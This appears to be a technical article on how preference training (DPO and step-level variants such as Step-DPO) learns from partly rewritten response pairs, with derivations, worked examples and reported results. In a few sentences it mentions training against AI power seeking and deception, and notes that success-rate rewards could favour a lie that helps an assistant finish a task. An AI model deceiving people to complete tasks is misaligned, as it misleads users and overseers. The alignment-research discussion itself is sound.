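# What preference labels on partly rewritten responses teach a model

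## How a preference label trains a model on two overlapping responses

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons. A person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better. The better one is called the chosen response and the other the rejected response, and together with the mark they form a preference pair. Developers use these pairs once a model can write fluently and follow instructions, either to make its answers more helpful and accurate or to train out misbehaviour. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 Anthropic study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 95% of the methods that AI agents proposed against power seeking used preference optimisation.

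The two responses in a preference pair are usually sampled independently. Some methods instead cut, regenerate or replace part of an existing response, so that the two responses share much of their text. The altered text is a hybrid response, since it is no longer one continuous sample, and the point where text from one source meets text from another is its boundary. This approach is appealing because, if two solutions to an algebra problem match for six lines and diverge at the seventh, the label seems to be about line seven. How far training uses the label that way depends on how the loss, the number that training tries to make small, is calculated.

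### Four ways to build a hybrid

Cutting removes part of a response, most often the end, and keeps the rest. When a full answer is paired with its own first half, the two responses are identical up to the cut, and they differ in length as well as in the content removed.

Regenerating keeps a response up to some point and has a model write a new continuation from there. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds a small correction before the new continuation. An editing program finds the first place where a model's reasoning breaks an instruction, such as an instruction to reason in Chinese, and inserts a correction that averages fewer than two tokens (words or pieces of words). The model then continues from the corrected text. If the new continuation also breaks the instruction, the program corrects that too.

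Replacing a middle passage leaves the text on both sides unchanged. In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) work with models that extract facts from documents into structured records. They make a rejected response by changing one label in a correct record and keeping the rest. The new label is wrong but plausible, chosen from the labels the model tends to confuse with the correct one.

In the remaining construction, an editor goes through the whole response and changes only what needs improving. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a stronger model revise a weaker model's answers this way and used the revision as the chosen response. The changes may appear anywhere, including the first sentence.

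None of these constructions settles which member of the pair is the better one. An editor can repair an error or plant one.

### From a mark to a loss

Training needs a number to reduce, and getting from a mark to a number takes some assumption about where preferences come from. The standard assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a hidden quality score $r(x,y)$ and makes the chance of preferring one response to another depend only on the gap between their scores:

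$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 about 88%.

A reward model learns such scores from labelled pairs. It is a language model with an added final layer that outputs a single number, trained to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the older method, reinforcement learning then trains a language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

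Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. The best possible language model under that drift penalty has a known mathematical form, and one can solve the formula backwards for the reward. Apart from a term that depends only on the prompt, and so drops out when two responses to the same prompt meet in a comparison, the answer is

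$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability from the reference model (a frozen copy from before training), and $\beta$ is a constant that sets the strength of the drift penalty. The quantity $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. It is positive for texts that have become more probable since training began and negative for texts that have become less so. Putting it in place of $r$ in the reward model's loss gives the loss of Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO:

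$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The expression inside the brackets is the margin, the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. To see what a training step does, one takes the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes as the model's parameters $\theta$ change:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}$$

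Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor in front sets the strength of this push. It starts at $\beta/2$, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, grows towards $\beta$ on pairs that the implicit reward ranks incorrectly, and shrinks towards zero on pairs where the chosen response has a large lead. The chosen response can still become less probable during training, because the loss depends only on its lead over the rejected response (likelihood displacement).

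### What cancels when two responses share text

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and every token before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the implicit reward is a sum too:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})}$$

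The symbol $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) interprets each term as the reward DPO learns for one token.

When two responses have the same opening, the terms for that opening cancel in the sum. Up to the first differing token, both responses have the same tokens after the same preceding text, so each term appears twice with equal value, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms therefore drop out of the margin, and their gradients cancel too. Fodeh and colleagues derive this for their records and note a drawback. If the model gives a correct token in the shared opening a low probability, DPO does not directly raise it.

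It is tempting to suppose that a shared ending cancels too. It doesn't, because the same words now come after different words. Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a planned city in the south-east", and make a rejected version by replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney". The last six words are identical on the page. But the model's probability for "a planned city" after "Canberra" is one number and its probability for the same phrase after "Sydney" is another, and training can shift the two by different amounts. (In this case the phrase is also true in one sentence and false in the other.)

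Suppose that, some way into training, the log-ratios $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the three stretches come to the following. The figures are invented.

| Stretch | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Edited passage | +0.5 | −0.7 | 1.2 |
| Identical ending | +0.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| Whole response | +0.9 | −0.8 | 1.7 |

With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 0.17 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.17)$, or about 0.61, down from 0.69 at the start of training. The identical ending supplies 0.5 of the total difference of 1.7, nearly a third. The factor in front of the gradient is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.17)$, about 0.046. It multiplies the gradient of every token's log-probability after the split, including the city, the comma, "a" and "planned", with a plus sign in one response and a minus sign in the other. The log-ratios in the table affect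 this common factor only through their total, so they do not give some tokens more weight than others.

In practice, the upward and downward pushes on the probability of an identical ending partly cancel. The network computes both probabilities from the same parameters, so if its internal state at "planned" is almost the same in the two sentences, raising the word's probability in one and lowering it in the other has almost no net effect. This isn't guaranteed, and the cancellation should be weaker the more the edit changes what a reader would expect next.

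The probabilities of the shared opening's tokens can still change despite the cancellation. These tokens get no direct training signal, but their probabilities depend on the same parameters that the later tokens update. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) analyses the extreme case of responses that differ only in their last token, using a simplified model where training adjusts only the final layer. In this setting, the longer the shared opening, the more likely the probabilities of both responses are to rise together or fall together.

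The position of the first difference therefore matters a great deal, and it varies across the four constructions. In a cut pair, the responses first differ where the shorter one stops. In a regenerated pair, they differ at or soon after the restart, and any overlap after that is by chance. When a middle passage is replaced, the edit may change only one word, but under DPO everything after that word also contributes to the gradient. When a revision of the whole response rewords the first sentence, almost no shared opening is left to cancel, even if the editing is light.

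### A common factor and unequal pushes

Token updates share a common factor but differ in size. Before a language model outputs probabilities, it computes a raw score, or logit, for each candidate token. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) derives the DPO gradient on these logits. For the token that actually appears in the text, the size of the gradient is the common factor times $(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model currently gives that token. In the example, the gradient has size 0.0046 for a token with 90% probability and 0.041, nine times as much, for a token with 10%.

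Measurements from reinforcement learning, where the gradient has a similar form, support this for the model as a whole. According to *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025), a token's gradient over all parameters grows roughly in proportion to $1-p$. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) reports that the gradient from only the tokens with probability below 0.2 was about four times as long as the full gradient, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as long as the full one. A subset's gradient can be longer than the full gradient because contributions from different tokens partly cancel when added together. Neither paper measured DPO on hybrid responses, so the exact ratios may not carry over.

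In a hybrid response, an erroneous word gets a large push if the model assigns it a low probability, which is what one wants. But when a person or a different model writes the replacement passage, its vocabulary and phrasing may also be improbable under the model in training, even where the content is fine. Those improbable tokens then get larger pushes than the rest of the response for reasons unrelated to the mistake. This should happen less with on-policy text, which the model in training wrote itself.

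Fodeh and colleagues think it matters that so much of the update falls outside the edit. They call the effect gradient dilution. In their records, a few tokens carry the decision, and most of the rest are brackets, commas and field names. They found that under DPO and its whole-response variants, a substantial part of the update goes to these formatting tokens. Their method, which adds weight to correct tokens the model is unsure of, did better than those variants. But it also raises the probability of shared openings, which DPO does not, so the improvement doesn't isolate the effect of dilution.

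A cleaner comparison comes from Yakovleva and colleagues, though they used a plain imitation loss instead of a preference loss and left a DPO version of their method for future work. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, to follow instructions about things like format and language while reasoning. They used one set of repaired reasoning traces in two ways. When the model had to imitate every token of the traces, the share of test problems on which its reasoning obeyed the instruction rose from 13% to about 40%. When the loss covered only the repaired tokens, the share rose to 87%. The second version also had a penalty that kept the model close to the original on the rest of the text, so concentrating the loss on the repairs may not account for the entire gap, but the gap is large enough that it probably explains some of it. These results don't show whether the same would hold for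 deception or power seeking.

### What the label leaves open

A preference label marks which of two responses is better. When one response is a partial rewrite of the other, they differ only in the rewritten stretch, but the label doesn't show which part of that stretch makes one response better. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) makes the general point that an objective on whole responses constrains the sum of the token rewards but only weakly determines how that sum is split across tokens.

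If the opening in the Canberra example stays as it was, but the edited passage has log-ratios of +0.1 and −0.1 and the ending +0.5 and −1.0, the totals are still +0.9 and −0.8, so the margin and the loss don't change. But a user who asks for the capital of Australia would much prefer the model trained with the original figures, because it is half as likely as the reference model to write "Sydney". With the new figures, the trained model is only about a tenth less likely than the reference model to write "Sydney", and has mainly become less likely to continue with "a planned city" after it.

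*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) describes a related ambiguity in how the person giving the label compares responses. Suppose a judge compares two solutions to a maths problem, one correct and one with a slip in line four that ruins the answer. The judge could score them by reward, with one point for a correct final answer, so the flawed solution loses its point on the last line. The judge could also score them by advantage, meaning how far each step falls short of the best step available at that moment. The flawed solution then loses its point in line four, assuming that a writer who made no mistakes would have got the answer and that the slip puts it out of reach. Either way, the solutions end up one point apart. When both responses are complete attempts from the same starting point and each step has a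 definite result, the paper's two models of preference predict the same choices, so we can't tell from a label which one the judge followed.

DPO does lean toward blaming line four, because its token rewards always form an advantage function for some underlying reward, as Rafailov and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper. Which underlying reward that is depends on the training data. To show that the result can be sensible, they took a summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and edited two details by hand, changing a salary of 38,000 to 250,000 and an entry-level position to a management position. A DPO-trained model's token rewards picked out both false details and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but it covers only a few tokens in one example, which the researchers call representative, from a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and they describe the finding as qualitative.

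Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked token rewards through training and found only limited overlap between the tokens with the largest rewards early on and those with the largest at the end. They also cite an earlier observation that large rewards often fall on punctuation and line breaks, which they attribute to measuring too early. When they gave tokens unequal weights that followed these changing rewards, one 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general instruction following, rose from 40.8% to 50.6%, but its score on MT-Bench, another chat test, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. The way rewards are split across tokens therefore affects the resulting model, and DPO does not obviously find a good split by itself. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, start from the same complaint, that a whole-response objective cannot precisely locate the local fault in an otherwise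 acceptable answer.

Repetition is probably the best reason to expect a model to learn which part of a rejected response was at fault. A single pair doesn't identify that part, but a dataset contains thousands of pairs. If "Sydney" appears in rejected responses with a hundred different endings, the training updates on those endings point in many directions, while the updates against "Sydney" add up.

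### Reward models that read the whole text

Shared openings cancel exactly in DPO because it sums over tokens, but a separate reward model has no such sum. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a model runs the prompt and complete response through the network to get a list of numbers, the hidden representation $h$, and computes the score as a weighted sum $\langle u, h\rangle$. A training step moves the weights $u$ in the direction $h_w - h_l$, the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected responses. Features the two responses share may well come out similar in both representations and largely cancel, but each representation mixes the opening with everything after it, so there is no separate term for the opening to subtract. The label also still covers the whole response, whereas a process reward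 model scores each step separately.

Razin and colleagues trained a separate reward model and an implicit reward on the same pairs with the same loss, and found that the implicit reward handled rewording worse. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with some statement, and the researchers wrote four chosen responses that expressed agreement and four rejected ones that expressed disagreement. Both kinds of reward ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate reward model stayed perfect, while the implicit reward got only about 2% right. They explain that raising the probability of one wording can lower the probability of another wording of the same thought. On ordinary chat data, the implicit reward also did worse on reworded and translated responses, though by much less, and it did as well or better on new subject matter.

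This is a particular concern for DPO on hybrid responses, because the loss most directly rewards favoring the chosen tokens over the rejected ones, and an edited pair may contain only one wording of the mistake and one wording of its repair.

### The error, its location or a cue

A pair of overlapping responses can teach a model to stop making the error. It can also teach the model to recognise where the error is, so that its token rewards (or a reward model's score) drop there. Or it can teach the model to react to a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without making a response better.

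A model can learn to rank responses accurately without learning to write the better ones. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used the DPO loss to train a small model on a graph puzzle: finding a route that visits every point once and returns to the start. The chosen responses were valid routes and the rejected responses were invalid ones. The trained model's implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs. But when asked to produce a route, the model never wrote a valid one, even for the graphs it had trained on. This puzzle is an extreme case, because checking a route is much easier than finding one, but it shows that high accuracy on held-out pairs is poor evidence that a model has stopped making a mistake.

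Spurious cues are both the main argument for hybrid responses and the main worry about them. Two independent samples differ in wording, order, length, tone and other ways. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues argue that every irrelevant difference makes it harder to work out which part of a response led to the label, a problem known as credit assignment. Sharing most of the text removes many of those differences. *DCRM* (2025) uses this idea to score preference pairs, with a high score for pairs that have many wanted differences and few differences overall. It measures the overall difference by the number of token edits between the two responses and the gap in their probabilities under the reference model.

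The consistency of the differences matters as well as their number. A stray difference between two independent samples favours the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected response in others, so it mostly averages out over a large dataset. An editing procedure makes the same kind of change every time. If it always shortens the rejected response, or always adds another model's phrasing to the chosen one, that repetition helps DPO pick up the change just as well as it helps DPO pick out "Sydney".

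## Regenerating from the first wrong step (Step-DPO)

In Step-DPO, the model being trained rewrites its own answers, which reduces the risk that it learns to react to another author's phrasing. Lai, Tian and colleagues introduced the method in *Step-DPO* (June 2024) for multi-step mathematics problems. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a version of it both as a baseline and as part of a combined training pipeline.

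Lai and colleagues observe that wrong answers to math problems usually begin well, with the first error often coming midway. When ordinary DPO rejects the whole answer, it also pushes down the correct steps before the error. This applies when the preferred and rejected answers are sampled independently, because if they share an opening, its terms cancel in the loss. Lai and colleagues keep the DPO loss but change its inputs.

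### From a wrong answer to a pair

The model first attempts problems with known answers, using a prompt that makes it number its steps. The researchers keep the responses that reach a wrong answer. A person or OpenAI's GPT-4 then finds the first incorrect step in each response, which becomes the rejected step. Next, the original model gets the problem and the correct steps before the error, and writes several new continuations. The researchers select from the continuations that reach the known answer, keeping only the first new step as the chosen one.

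The paper's example asks for the least positive integer $x$ such that $x + 4609 \equiv 2104 \pmod{12}$. In the first three steps, the model rewrites this as $x \equiv 2104 - 4609 \pmod{12}$ and correctly computes $2104 - 4609 = -2505$. In step four, it adds multiples of 12 to get a positive number, writes $-2505 + 12\cdot 210 = 30$, and gets the answer 6. GPT-4 or a person marks step four as the first error. In a new continuation from step three, the model divides −2505 by 12, gets a remainder of −9, and adds 12 to get the correct answer, 3. The preference pair consists of the two versions of step four.

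With $s_w$ for the chosen step, $s_l$ for the rejected one and $s_{1:k-1}$ for the correct steps before them, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal L = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w\mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_w\mid x, s_{1:k-1})}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l\mid x, s_{1:k-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_l\mid x, s_{1:k-1})}\right)$$

This is the DPO loss with the correct steps moved into the prompt. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) remark in *Full-Step-DPO* that it resembles a way of constructing data more than a new objective, which seems right. A shared opening would cancel in the loss anyway, but Step-DPO also removes the text after the disputed step, so that text contributes nothing to the gradient.

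GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step and the preference pair begins there, so the model being trained never has to locate the error itself. Any misjudgement about the location also affects the training data. If the judge picks a step that is too late, the shared opening contains the error and the chosen step is at best a way of recovering from it. If the judge picks a step that is too early, training lowers the probability of a step that was fine.

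### What the method gained

Lai and colleagues built about 10,000 such pairs and tested the trained models on MATH, a set of 5,000 test problems in subjects from algebra to number theory. Most of their starting models had already learned to imitate 299,000 worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT). They also ran ordinary DPO on two of these models, using 5,000 pairs for each method. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved.

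| Model | Before | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2-72B-SFT | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

The larger model's 3.0-point gain means it solved about 150 more problems, a decent improvement from 10,000 pairs. The smaller model solved 50 more. A single score near 55% on 5,000 problems has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so a one-point gain is weak evidence of improvement, and doubling the number of pairs did not increase it. Four other SFT models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, gained between 1.2 and 2.6 points. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more untapped potential that the method can bring out. On GSM8K, an easier set of word problems, no SFT model gained more than 1.1 points.

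Step-DPO beats ordinary DPO in both rows, but the comparison doesn't show why. The paper does not describe how the researchers built the whole-answer pairs for the DPO runs. Step-DPO also changes several things at once: the two responses share an opening, the pair begins at an error a judge found, and the text after that step is removed. A DPO run on the same openings with the full continuations kept would have shown how much the later text matters.

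Lai and colleagues also plot how often each model's implicit reward ranks held-out pairs correctly, and by what margin. The DPO models do poorly on both measures, and Lai and colleagues conclude that these models cannot pinpoint errors in wrong answers. The caption refers to an appendix for details, but the only version they have posted has no appendix, so it is unclear which pairs each model ranked. If the DPO models ranked complete answers while the Step-DPO models ranked single steps, the DPO models had a different and probably harder task, because complete answers differ in many ways unrelated to the error. Even a fair comparison would not show that a model can pinpoint errors, because a step pair already begins at the error. A model can also rank nearly every pair correctly without being able to write a single good response, as the graph puzzle of Razin and colleagues showed.

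### Who writes the correction

The chosen step is on-policy text. Lai and colleagues compared this with having GPT-4 correct the wrong step. Training on GPT-4's corrections raised Qwen2-7B-SFT's accuracy on MATH from 54.8% to 55.1%, while training on the model's own steps raised it to 55.8%.

The paper's explanation is that GPT-4's wording is very improbable under the model in training, and that "gradient decay" makes it hard to raise the probability of such text. The details were left to the missing appendix. This explanation can be consistent with the finding that improbable tokens get larger pushes, because DPO rewards a relative rise in probability. Suppose, with invented log-probabilities, that a GPT-4 step starts at −80 under the reference model and training raises it to −60. At $\beta = 0.4$, the value used for the 7B model, this adds 8 to the margin. The common factor in front of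 the gradient falls below a thousandth of its maximum and training on the pair practically stops, although the model is still never going to write that step. A step that was fairly likely to begin with needs a much smaller rise before the model actually writes it. This mechanism is only one possible explanation.

Authorship may also have become a spurious cue. If GPT-4 writes every chosen step and the model writes every rejected one, a model can rank all the pairs by style without checking any arithmetic. Having one model write both steps from the same opening removes that cue. In effect, it also removes the boundary between the opening and the new step, because a continuation sampled from the model's own unaltered opening looks just like the rest of an uninterrupted answer if the sampling settings stay the same. The effect of selection remains, since only steps that led to a right answer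 can become chosen steps.

The measured difference is 0.7 points on one small model, or about 35 problems, so it is thin evidence by itself. The two sets of steps may also have been filtered differently, since the model's own steps had to lead to a correct answer and the paper mentions no such test for GPT-4's. Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) provide better evidence in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate correct solutions to machine-written problems. Training on solutions the model had sampled itself worked as well as training on twice as many problems with solutions from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of this benefit came from having several solutions per problem, but with one solution each, training on the model's own text still gave a score more than a point higher. There were no rejected responses,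 so the benefit could not have come from authorship serving as a cue for a label.

### What one step can teach

In the modular-arithmetic example, the rejected step uses a sound method, adding multiples of 12 to −2505. Its only mistake is in the sum, since $-2505 + 12\cdot 210$ is 15, not 30, and 15 leaves the correct remainder of 3. But the two versions of step four differ from their first word, so the loss pushes down the probability of the whole rejected step, including its accurate description of the method. It raises the probability of a step that uses a different method and is more than twice as long. From this pair a model could learn to multiply more carefully, to prefer division, or to write longer steps. If the model was confident in its wrong sum, the push against "30" may even be one of the weaker ones, because the push on a token shrinks as the token's probability grows.

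Repetition helps less here than it did with "Sydney", because arithmetic slips produce a different wrong number each time. More general mistakes could recur across 10,000 pairs, such as skipping the intermediate results in a calculation, and training may then reinforce the habit of writing them out. That habit would be useful, but it is different from detecting errors and hard to distinguish from a preference for length. Lai and colleagues do not report how the lengths of chosen and rejected steps compare.

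The researchers show responses to one problem from before and after training, which asks how many integers $t$ have a square root between 2 and 3.5. Both versions of Qwen2-72B-Instruct (a chat model) correctly find that $t$ lies between 4 and 12.25, list the integers from 5 to 12, and then note that $t$ must be strictly less than 12.25. The original model wrongly excludes 12 for this reason and answers 7, while the Step-DPO model includes it and correctly answers 8. The Step-DPO model still begins that sentence with "However", even though no exception follows. Training seems to have changed one local decision and left the surrounding prose alone, as the method is meant to do, though this is a single example that the researchers picked.

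If the judge has correctly identified the first wrong step, every training pair starts from an opening without errors, so the model gets no direct practice at noticing or repairing earlier errors. This matters more for long answers, where some error is likely. The same limit would probably apply if someone used the method against deception, which none of these papers tried. Training could make the first deceptive sentence less likely, but it would not directly teach the model how to continue after writing one.

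### Preferences between steps as advantages

Setlur and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect step pairs to teach something useful. They measure how much each step changes the chance of reaching the right answer. Let $Q$ be the share of continuations from a given point that succeed. The advantage $A$ of a step is $Q$ after the step minus $Q$ before it. One can estimate $Q$ by sampling continuations and counting the successes.

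Their theorem concerns pairs that share an opening and differ in the next step. The opening and the rejected step come from the model as it was before training, and the chosen step comes up with a probability that depends on how far its advantage exceeds the rejected step's. For such pairs, the model that minimises the DPO loss also maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\sum_i \log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})\,\exp\big(A(x,y_{<i};y_i)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

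where $y_i$ is now a whole step. This is the objective of advantage-weighted reinforcement learning. The model imitates its own earlier steps, but gives more weight to those that improved its chances. In effect, training multiplies each step's old probability by $\exp(A/\beta)$ and rescales the products so that they sum to one.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model at step four of the remainder problem divides two-thirds of the time and then succeeds in 90% of cases, and otherwise adds multiples of 12 and always gets the sum wrong. Its overall chance of success at this point is 60%, so dividing has an advantage of +0.3 and adding has −0.6. With $\beta = 0.4$, the multipliers are about 2.1 and 0.22. After rescaling, the model divides 95% of the time and succeeds in about 85% of cases. It has learned to avoid a sound method that it tends to get wrong, though it still can't add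 correctly. In this light, pushing down the whole rejected step is less wasteful than it looked.

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves nearly the same theorem. There, the reference model writes the opening and both next steps, and the preference between the steps follows from their advantages under that model. The proof uses the fact that, when labels follow the Bradley–Terry model for some reward $r$, DPO's best model multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The advantage can then replace $r$. The theorem describes the best possible model, given exact advantages and enough pairs, and gives no estimate of how close an actual training run gets to it.

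Step-DPO meets these conditions only in part, so the theorems support it by analogy at most. Its judge looks for incorrect steps, but an incorrect step may do little harm to the model's chances if the model usually corrects such errors later. The chosen step has to lead to the right answer only once, so a poor step can qualify by luck if the model samples enough continuations. In the theorem, the worse of two steps sometimes wins, and how often it wins determines how large a gap DPO learns. Step-DPO's labels are fixed, so the same step always wins. The loss then keeps falling as the margin grows, and only the end of training limits the margin.

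The main experiments of Setlur and colleagues also depart from their theorem. Following an earlier method by Hwang and colleagues, they cut each wrong answer at the first step where the estimated chance of success is lowest, and pair it with a complete correct solution that need not begin the same way. Models trained on these pairs did as well on GSM8K and MATH as models trained to imitate GPT-4 and Gemini solutions to eight times as many problems, or the model's own correct solutions to about four times as many. Ordinary DPO, which paired right and wrong answers without regard to steps, did not improve on the starting model, even after the researchers tuned $\beta$. So the choice of where to cut probably mattered a lot, although the cut pairs also contain an obvious spurious cue, since a rejected response normally stops before it reaches an answer.

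Yu and colleagues tested more directly whether location matters. Their method, GPO, looks for the step with the highest advantage, which is more a turning point than an error, and samples new continuations from there. With PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, GPO reached 87.9% accuracy on a 500-problem version of MATH. Restarting from randomly chosen steps gave 79.9%, about the same as the 79.6% of PPO without restarts. With DPO, where GPO pairs a good and a bad continuation from the same step, accuracy rose from 82.4% to 86.8%. As they write the algorithm, both continuations include the critical step, so its contribution to the DPO loss cancels and the pair trains only what comes after it. Their theorem, however, is about choosing the critical step.

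### Right answers that hide wrong steps

A continuation can reach the right answer despite a wrong step, because two errors may cancel or the model may correct an error later. Lai and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a person or GPT-4 can filter out such cases, but they don't report how many there were. Step-DPO is especially vulnerable to errors that the model later corrects. If a continuation makes an error in step four and corrects it in step six, the pair includes step four as the chosen step but leaves out the correction.

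Setlur and colleagues call such steps spurious. In their example, Betty has half the money for a wallet that costs 100 dollars. Her parents give her 15 dollars and her grandparents give her twice as much. A model correctly works out that she still needs 5 dollars, but along the way it writes that she needs $100 \times 2 = 200$ in total, a figure it never uses. To measure the harm from such steps, the researchers sampled steps that usually led to wrong answers and inserted them into solutions that still ended correctly. A model trained to imitate these solutions did worse than the model that had produced the data, and often wrote more spurious steps. Training with step-level pairs then improved accuracy by more than 6%. In another experiment, they cut correct answers off at weak steps and added the shortened answers as rejected responses. This lowered the error on MATH at every dataset size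 they tried.

Their remedy works only if the model fails often enough that a bad step lowers its success rate. If the model has practically memorised the training problems, it can write a spurious step and still get the right answer, so the step appears harmless and training reinforces it. They showed a related failure on a toy problem, finding a path through a star-shaped graph, where only the first move is hard. Step-level training sharply reduced errors when it started from a model with little or moderate training, but did no better than imitation when it started from an overtrained one.

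Success rates measure whether a step helps to reach the goal. In mathematics, steps that help are usually also correct, but this may not be true elsewhere. A lie that helps an assistant finish its task would have a positive advantage, and only a judge who reads the step itself would reject it.

### Without the judge, or beyond the first error

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and needs costly labels from GPT-4 or people. Their alternative, Full-Step-DPO, goes back to complete, independently sampled answers and gives every step a weight. A process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1. In the chosen answer, step $i$ with score $r_i$ gets the weight

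$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}$$

and in the rejected answer the sign of $\gamma$ flips, so that low-scoring steps get the larger push. The reward model needs no outside judge because its training labels are crude: every step in an answer counts as correct if the final result is correct, and as wrong otherwise. A sound opening step in a failed answer gets the wrong label. But with 32 sampled answers per problem, a step that appears mostly in successful ones should still end up with a high score.

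The researchers also tested the older methods. The table gives their MATH scores in percent.

| Model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2 | 24.8 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B-SFT | 32.6 | 23.4 | 31.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 51.7 | 52.9 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2-7B-SFT | 53.9 | 20.0 | 54.9 | 55.4 |

Full-Step-DPO scores highest in every row. Its lead over Step-DPO is only 0.3 and 0.5 points in the last two rows, where Xu and colleagues used the models released with the Step-DPO paper. The lead is 1.6 and 3.2 points for the other two Step-DPO models, which Xu and colleagues trained on the published pairs. Those pairs came from other models' answers, so the training lacked the on-policy text that the Step-DPO paper describes as crucial.

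The DPO column is stranger, because DPO greatly lowered Qwen2-7B-SFT's score here, while Lai and colleagues had found that it slightly improved the same model. One difference is that Xu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05 instead of 0.4, which lets a model drift much further from the reference model. Whatever the cause, it is hard to say how much any step-level method improves on DPO when the DPO baseline can score anywhere between 20% and 55%.

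It is also unclear how much the step scores contribute. At the paper's setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, the best step in an answer gets at most 1.65 times the weight of the worst. The weights in each answer add up to one, so each step of a ten-step answer gets about a tenth of the weight it would have under DPO. This gives long and short answers the same total weight, which might prevent some of the damage by itself. But Xu and colleagues report that accuracy falls when $\gamma$ is too low or too high, so the scores probably contribute something.

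Other papers also compare steps but choose them differently. *CPL* (2024) accepts that pairs built at the first error may be more accurate, but argues that they explore too few of the possible lines of reasoning, and includes estimated advantages in the DPO loss. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* uses a version of Step-DPO that replaces GPT-4 with a process reward model, whose labels are based on at least eight sampled completions per step. This removes the outside judge but introduces the blind spot of success rates.

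Researchers have also applied step pairs to agents, models that act over many steps by using tools or software. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes CausalFlow, a method that finds the step responsible for a failure by changing a step and checking whether the outcome changes. Each step identified this way is paired with a validated correction. This test gives stronger evidence that a step caused the failure than a judge's reading does, because the alternative has been tried. It can also be harder to run than in mathematics. A model can resample step four of a proof from the text of the first three steps, but resampling an agent's fourth action may require someone to restore the files or the web page first.

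## Corrupting a correct solution from a chosen step (Step-Controlled DPO)

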